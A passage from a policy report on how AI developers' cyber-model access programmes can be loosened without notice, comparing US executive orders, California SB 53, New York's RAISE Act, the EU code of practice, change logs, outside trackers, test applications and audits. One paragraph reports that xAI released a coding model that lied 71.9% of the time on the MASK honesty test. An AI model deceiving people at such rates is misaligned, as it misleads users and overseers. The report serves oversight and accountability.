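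The government had asked for a temporary limit and then agreed to lift it, so the loosening was planned. Outsiders could not tell whether further testing had justified the date of the wider release. OpenAI had said at launch that the model did not reach the Critical level in its framework and that testing would continue during the preview, but it had not named a test result that would allow or delay that release.

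### The framework nobody outside can read

The government's authority to review models before release comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the action against Anthropic. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text. The order set a 60-day deadline for two things:

- a classified test of hacking ability, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model a "covered frontier model"
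- a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and work with officials to choose those partners

The 30-day period therefore comes before the first outside customers get the model, and the public may wait longer. The order also says that this section does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

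Officials finished the framework on time but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on 4 August that only participating companies would get the details. According to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model had to be closed (its developer does not publish its files), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew too little about.

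Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It also wanted the documents that identified the trusted partners. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. They included a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). The government withheld the framework under exemptions for classified information, information that other laws protect, and internal deliberations.

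In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, that the secrecy had left it unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to the framework, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner called the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner's article for the Center for American Progress argued that the action against Anthropic worked as a threat to every other developer. It gave a hypothetical case in which officials secretly gave one political party early access before an election and refused it to the other.

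The order formally disclaims licensing, and companies have agreed to take part, as the administration can point out. But OpenAI accepted the government's request two weeks after Anthropic had lost two products to an export order, so it had good reason to doubt that it could refuse without consequences. The Center for American Progress also accepted that the government might sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wanted Congress to give the president a temporary power to do so, with disclosure and court review.

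Publishing the classified test could show attackers which models were most useful and let developers train for the answers, so there is good reason to keep it secret. Those risks hardly apply to the criteria for trusted partners. The export limits of the 1990s specified exact computer speeds and buyers' countries, so GAO could test the reasons for each change. In 2026 the government could change its threshold for a covered model, or admit a new kind of trusted partner, without outsiders noticing.

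### Government reviewers at Anthropic's highest tier

The government also takes part in some decisions about individual customers. It jointly reviews applications for Specialized Access, the top tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Applicants must list the work they can't do in the tier below, and Anthropic sets no target time for a decision.

The government's review could counteract commercial pressure, because officials may know about threats that Anthropic is unaware of, and the government doesn't lose a sale when an applicant is rejected. But Anthropic has not said which agency takes part, what the agency checks or whether it can veto an application. If the government became stricter towards foreign power companies, for example, a rejected company might not learn whether Anthropic or an official had made the decision.

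### One edited help page

Disclosure laws instead require the developer to explain its actions. Suppose a large developer offers a cyber tier only to organisations. On 1 December 2026, it edits one line of a help page so that individuals can apply too, and doesn't announce the change. Whether it must disclose the change depends mostly on which document contained the old criterion.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

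If the framework limited the cyber tier to organisations, the help page edit would probably require a material change to the framework, and the developer would have to publish the new version and its reasons for the change by 31 December. If the framework said only that the developer vets users of its cyber models, the developer could edit the help page without changing the framework and would not have this duty. The law requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to safeguards, but not to list every condition a customer must meet.

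The law narrows the duty further by defining catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Cyberattacks count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A developer could argue that this largely excludes a tier in which human testers direct the model, although the definition might still apply if the model works alone for hours.

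SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include any generally applicable restrictions on the model's use, so it might have to mention the criteria if the tier opened to individuals on the same day as a new model. The developer must also follow its framework and not make materially misleading statements about doing so. If the framework still included a promise that every user belonged to a vetted organisation, admitting individuals would break that promise, regardless of the wording on the help page.

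Even when the 30-day rule applies, it permits what this report counts as an unannounced change. Individuals could start using the tier on 1 December, and the public might not hear about it until 31 December. Congress's 1997 rule for computer exports instead required an explanation first and then a wait.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act would have nearly the same effect, but later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law's requirements are due to start on 1 January 2027, so it would not require notice of the 1 December edit. If the developer instead changed a criterion in its framework on 4 January 2027, it would have until 3 February to publish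 the change and a justification.

Both state laws face federal opposition. President Trump sought a single national approach to AI in his December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but a court or Congress could block such a law.

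The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with access more directly. It gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risks", including help with large-scale cyberattacks, whether or not a person directs the model. It gives, as examples of safety measures, limiting access to vetted users and widening access gradually based on monitoring.

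A signatory must keep two documents, one of which is a framework for managing risk across its models. Whenever the signatory updates the framework, it must record how and why the framework changed, and give the new version to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming the update. If the help-page edit required an update and the developer confirmed it on 1 December, the AI Office would have to receive the new version by 8 December.

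The other document is a report on each model that explains why its risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined this explanation, such as a material change in how people use the model. If the explanation relied on only vetted organisations being able to write exploits with the model, admitting individuals would remove part of it. The developer would then have to revise the report and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of confirming the update. When a developer changes the model itself, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. It is debatable whether this rule applies when the developer changes only who can use the model.

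The developer could still decide that the edit was too small to matter. The code requires fresh reports on a company's most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, so the AI Office might learn of the change then. The public might not, because signatories publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
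|---|---|---|---|
| Does the 1 December edit require notice? | If it materially changes the published framework | No, but a similar edit in 2027 might | If it changes the framework or undermines the model report |
| Who receives the notice? | The public | The public | The AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |
| Deadline | 30 days after the change | 30 days after the change | Five business days after the developer confirms the update |
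| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary code, with the Commission able to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026 |

A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would risk a fine of $1 million (0.01% of its revenue) for a violation in California and up to $300 million in the EU. The EU fine would be for breaking the AI Act, since the code is voluntary.

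None of these rules works well when a developer keeps a criterion but checks it less strictly. If reviewers stopped calling applicants' referees, for example, the developer would have no new wording to publish. It might be breaking a promise in its framework, but a regulator would have to learn about the reviewers' practice before it could act.

### The White House accord

The newest commitments concern how developers supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving them legal force.

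The accord covers internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". In early December the companies agreed on dates for carrying it out. Each is to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Board reviews are also scheduled for January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

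The reported commitments do not cover customer eligibility. The companies have not publicly promised to keep their criteria at a certain level, to have auditors test how they vet applicants, or to tell anyone when they admit a new kind of customer. As reported, the accord would not require a company to give notice of the help-page edit.

The minimum standards could change this if they treated customer vetting as an internal control. They might require someone outside the sales team to approve exceptions, or require the company to keep dated copies of its criteria and reviewers' instructions. An auditor could then compare the written rule with a sample of decisions. None of the disclosure laws requires that comparison. But the companies are hiring the auditors themselves, as the Gujarat plants did before the experiment there. The auditors would also need access to rejected applications as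 well as approved ones.

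## Which mechanisms have prevented unannounced loosening

Rules requiring public notice have worked fairly well against unannounced changes to written criteria. They have done little to stop reviewers from checking less carefully, and they have seldom stopped a government or company that wanted to loosen the criteria. Other mechanisms fill some of these gaps, but none fills them all.

### Notice without restraint

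A supplier can fully obey a notice rule and still loosen its criteria. After Congress required notice and a waiting period for computer exports in 1997, the US government announced every increase in its limits. Just over four years later, civilian buyers in China could get computers 27 times as fast as before without a licence.

AI companies have also loosened rules openly. Before revising its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Some safety experts praised the company for publishing the new version voluntarily. Publication let critics respond but didn't make the new rule stricter. When Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described this as part of a trend in which companies weaken commitments as profit incentives grow.

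A company can also keep access strict without publishing its criteria. OpenAI kept its voice-cloning tool closed to most customers for more than a year, although it had published no standard for choosing partners. Outsiders would have struggled to notice if it had become less strict.

The firmest limits in the earlier cases were those the supplier could not change alone. Clearview needs a court's permission to reopen its face database to most private buyers. Congress's rule on satellite images of Israel kept the resolution limit at 2 metres for years after sharper French images went on sale. But an outside approver can also loosen a limit, as the FDA did in 2013 when it softened the fentanyl form after doctors and manufacturers complained.

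### Change logs and saved copies

A change log lists each revision of a document with its date and a description. Anthropic keeps one for its Responsible Scaling Policy and explains the revisions. OpenAI keeps one for its usage policies, but its January 2024 entry didn't mention that the company had deleted "military and warfare". Printing the old and new wording side by side would have shown the deletion.

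The criteria for the two cyber programmes are mostly on help pages, which give readers less information about changes. The pages in OpenAI's *Daybreak* help collection show only how long ago someone edited them. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* page allowed approved customers to use GPT-5.5 for "eligible defensive cybersecurity workflows". By 17 June, OpenAI had removed "defensive" from that sentence and added exploit development to the listed uses of its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Copies of the page from both dates carried the same label, "6 hours ago".

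The edit may have changed nothing in practice. The earlier page already listed penetration testing and red teaming, and the later one still described the approved work as defensive. But customers had no log entry from which to learn whether OpenAI had widened the permitted uses or only described them better.

### Outside trackers

Outsiders can build the missing log by saving pages and comparing them. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, does this for AI companies' safety policies on a site called Watchtower. It also checks whether companies keep their promises, and found that most of the 16 companies that made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul had not fully met them (The Midas Project, 2025).

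In early 2025 the group noticed that Anthropic had deleted its 2023 commitments to the White House from its website. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour them. The tracker prompted a public answer, but it could not show whether Anthropic's conduct had changed.

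Trackers can catch a company that ignores an unchanged rule if the evidence is public. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how xAI adopted a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the rule did not apply to coding models. The Midas Project could compare the rule with the score because both were public. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can make that comparison for their access gates, because applications and decisions are private.

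Trackers' coverage can also be incomplete. ConductAtlas' *Policy Drift Analysis* counted three significant changes to Anthropic's governance documents in the eight months from March 2026, including changes to its acceptable use policy. Anthropic changed its cyber help page more than three times between July and December. The tracker either doesn't follow that page or rates most of the edits as minor.

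### When the words stay the same

Suppose that Anthropic's reviewers call every client who gives a reference in October, but have stopped making these calls by December. A tracker that compares the October and December versions of the eligibility page will find identical wording, even though a firm that invents a client can now get in.

Strict rules about changing a policy's text could make unannounced loosening more likely, because if a company can't easily change a rule, the pressure moves to the people who apply it, whose decisions are harder to see. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original scaling policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

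Test applications can reveal that a check has weakened, as test purchases can for DNA sellers. An auditor might submit applications naming a referee who, if called, would deny knowing the firm. If reviewers skip the call 30% of the time, ten such applications have a 97% chance of exposing at least one failure (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If they skip it only 5% of the time, ten applications have a 40% chance, and the auditor would need 59 for a 95% chance. The developer would have to authorise the tests, since the false answers would otherwise break its terms.

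An auditor could also give current reviewers 100 applications that their predecessors refused a year ago, mixed with new ones and without the original decisions. Reviewers are never perfectly consistent, so the auditor should first run the exercise on recent refusals to get a baseline. If reviewers approve 5 of 100 recent refusals but 30 of the 100 year-old ones, the threshold has probably fallen. The reviewers must repeat the checks, including the telephone calls, or the exercise will measure only how they read the paperwork.

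Published counts give a weaker warning, though outsiders have made good use of such figures on computer exports and car emissions tests. A developer could publish the number of applications, approvals, refusals and removals for each tier every quarter. If the approval rate rose from 40% to 70% while the criteria stayed the same, outsiders would know to ask why, though the cause might be better applicants.

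A count of zero can also be informative, as it was in the fentanyl programme. If a cyber programme with thousands of users had never removed anyone for misuse, its users might be unusually honest, or its monitoring might be poor.

### Who handles the application

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for keeping reviewers financially independent, although it can't show how much independence would achieve on its own. Independence also protects mainly against loosening, and less against failure to disclose it, because a review team with no link to sales could still relax a check without telling anyone.

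Sales staff have had some role in the AI programmes. In July 2026 Anthropic told customers with sales-managed Enterprise or Team accounts to contact their sales representative to get started. Its *Cyber Use Case* form also directed organisations that store no data to a representative. By December every organisation had to apply through the same portal, but some customers on Amazon's cloud still had to ask their account team about an exemption from data retention.

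OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) invited organisations to contact their security provider or OpenAI's sales team. Salespeople who explain a form don't necessarily decide who gets access, and OpenAI tells customers that a purchase alone won't secure approval. But neither company states on its help pages who makes the final decision, whether sales staff can ask for exceptions, or whether anyone's bonus depends on approvals.

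### Approvals that expire

When an approval expires, the developer has to check the customer again. The new check can catch a firm that has changed owners or lost its accreditation, or one that should never have been approved. But when the two checks disagree, it can be unclear which was wrong, as OpenAI's reverification in August 2026 showed. A developer therefore needs to investigate a reversal before treating it as a corrected mistake.

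Requiring renewal does not prevent loosening if the second check is as weak as the first. Doctors in the fentanyl programme had to re-enrol every two years but still prescribed to ineligible patients. An expiry date on a restriction, unlike one on an approval, widens access if nobody acts. The extra conditions on new satellite images, for example, lapse after three years at most.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists a fixed end date for cyber approvals. In October Anthropic moved existing members of its verification programme into the new tiers without a fresh application, so some customers approved under the older, simpler requirements never had to meet the new ones. But OpenAI ends a user's access when their plan or login security no longer qualifies. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user reports losing access on 7 July 2026 only because a paid plan had lapsed, and being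 unable to regain it after resubscribing.

### Liability for misleading claims

US law forbids companies to deceive customers about their products or mislead investors about important facts. Facebook's "Verified Apps" badge closely resembles an access gate. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Facebook had told users it checked the security of apps with the badge, when it had checked them no more than other apps. Facebook settled and accepted an order against further misrepresentations. In 2019 it paid $100 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission allegations that it had told investors misuse of user data was merely possible when it knew misuse had occurred.

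These cases show that a company can be held liable when its checks fall short of a public statement it hasn't changed. But regulators acted long after the conduct began, and a company can lower its legal risk by promising less. Customers may have a legal claim if a developer says it calls every referee and then stops, but probably not if it promised only "appropriate verification".

Gallagher argues that disclosure law has already encouraged vagueness. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The framework contains less binding detail than Anthropic's voluntary scaling policy. If the law covers only the framework, Anthropic could weaken the voluntary policy without triggering the law's 30-day disclosure rule.

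### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | What it catches | What it misses | Who enforces it | Case behind the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and a waiting period | Changes to published limits | Poor reasons, weaker checks | Legislature | Computer exports: all increases announced, a badly supported one still took effect |
| Outside approval of changes | Changes the supplier wants to make alone | Loosening that the approver accepts | Regulator | Fentanyl: the FDA softened the 2013 form |
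| Court order | Breach of a fixed promise | Conduct outside the order | Court and opposing party | Clearview's 2022 settlement |
| Test purchases or applications | Weaker checks of an unchanged rule | Rare failures, if the sample is small | Auditor, regulator or journalist | The *Guardian*'s smallpox order, 2006 |
| Pressure from buyers | Standards that buyers can compare | Anything hidden from them | Large customers and funders | DNA screening: little proof that buyers stopped the 2009 proposal |
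| Disclosure law | Material changes to covered documents | Most help pages, reviewers' habits | State or EU authorities | SB 53: no public test on eligibility criteria yet |
| Self-reporting | Violations the supplier looks for and admits | Violations it profits from ignoring | Supplier, with a regulator reading the reports | Fentanyl: no reported cases despite many in claims data |
| Dated versions and a change log | Edits to written criteria | Vague entries, weaker checks | Supplier | OpenAI's January 2024 policy edit |
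| Outside trackers and archives | Edits that the supplier does not explain | Private decisions, unsaved pages | Nonprofits and journalists | The same edit, reported within two days |
| Published counts | Large shifts in outcomes | Shifts hidden by a change in applicants | Supplier, ideally with an auditor | Computer-export notices |
| Separation from sales | Exceptions made for revenue | Honest mistakes, quiet policy changes | Board or independent payer | Gujarat's pollution auditors |
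| Expiry and renewal | Customers who no longer qualify | A second check as weak as the first | Supplier | OpenAI's reverification, August 2026 |
| Liability for misleading claims | False statements about checks | Vague statements, undiscovered conduct | Regulators, customers and investors | Facebook's "Verified Apps" |

Logs and trackers are the easiest way to expose a rewritten criterion. They work best together, because a company is more likely to describe an edit honestly if someone else is comparing the pages. Only test applications and audits of real decisions examine how applicants are actually checked. None of the evidence comes from an AI access programme that used test applications and published the results, so their value in such programmes is inferred from other industries.

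### Impostors, stale rules and small defenders

Developers can object that publishing criteria lets impostors know what to prepare. This is a serious concern when applicants can meet a criterion with a well-written paragraph, such as a description of their security work. It matters less for evidence that reviewers confirm with another source, such as a CREST accreditation, because a criminal who knows that Anthropic accepts it still has to obtain it.

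Developers can publish what applicants must prove and keep their fraud signals secret. An auditor could hold the confidential instructions, and the developer could publish the date of each change to them and whether it made them looser or stricter. The developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of each version, a short code calculated from the text. The code would not reveal the contents, but the auditor could use it to confirm later that nobody had altered the file.

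A second objection is that fixed thresholds become outdated as equivalent models spread. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that AI changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. The export limits support this objection, because faster ordinary chips justified many of the increases. But a log and a notice period still allow the supplier to change the threshold, as long as it dates the change and gives its reasons.

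The wait needs to be short. OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.2 between February and November 2026, so the 180 days that Congress first required would have spanned several model releases. Two weeks might be enough for outsiders to question a planned loosening, and there should be an exception for emergencies, such as a widespread attack that defenders need help to stop. A developer should be able to tighten a rule immediately when it finds a danger, but customers need warning of routine changes such as new login requirements.

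The third objection, that heavy procedure keeps out small defenders, has the most direct evidence. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user describes passing the contractor's identity check but still being told that the account might be ineligible. An unpaid open-source maintainer in that position may give up, without the account team that a large company can ask for help.

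Change logs, counts and separation from sales, however, create work for the developer, not for applicants. Renewal does burden applicants, so a developer could renew low-tier users automatically unless something material has changed. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers possible subsidies to nonprofits, open-source maintainers and critical infrastructure organisations, which helps with fees but not with a failed check. Appeals would help more. On its July page, Anthropic acknowledged that it expected to refuse some eligible applicants and linked to an appeal form. Its December page tells refused applicants to reapply after seven days.

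### A minimal public record

A useful record for a programme such as Red Team Access could fit on one page and be updated every quarter and whenever a criterion changes. The table compares the record's fields with what OpenAI and Anthropic had published about their cyber programmes by early December 2026.

| Field | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Current criteria for each tier | Partly: general considerations, detailed login rules | Yes, with a list of evidence for Red Team Access |
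| Version number and effective date | No, only the time since the last edit | Partly: a 6 October date that later edits left in place |
| Log with old wording, new wording and reasons | No, though dated posts cover the main changes | No, though dated posts cover the main changes |
| How reviewers check each criterion | Partly: identity checks named, other checks undisclosed | Partly: preferred evidence named, depth of checking undisclosed |
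| Applications, approvals, refusals and removals | No, only rough targets for participants | No, only approximate membership of Project Glasswing |
| Number of exceptions and who can grant them | Admits that some individuals may have Red access, gives no number | Announced the transfer of existing members, gives no number |
| Who decides, and their link to sales | No | Partly: US government involvement in the top tier |
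| Length of approval and date of next review | No fixed term listed | No fixed term listed |
| Access through partners | Names 16 partners, describes safeguards only in general terms | Conditions for services and products, no count |
| Vetting errors and results of outside tests | Admitted the August fault, gave no number or cause | None published |

Anthropic discloses more about its current criteria and lets applicants download their application and terms, so customers can keep a dated copy. OpenAI has been more open about a specific vetting error. Neither company publishes the counts or test results that would reveal a weaker check. For tiers with very few customers, a developer could publish ranges such as "fewer than ten" to avoid identifying them.

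OpenAI's security-key rule shows what a log entry would add. In the spring, OpenAI still accepted passkeys stored in software. In August OpenAI announced the switch to hardware keys, and it later gave existing users an extra month. The entry for that extension would read:

- **Criterion:** physical security key for individual users
- **Old deadline:** 1 September 2026
- **New deadline:** 1 October 2026, for existing users
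- **Direction:** looser for one month
- **Date announced:** not stated on the help page
- **Reason:** not stated on the help page
- **Users affected:** not stated on the help page
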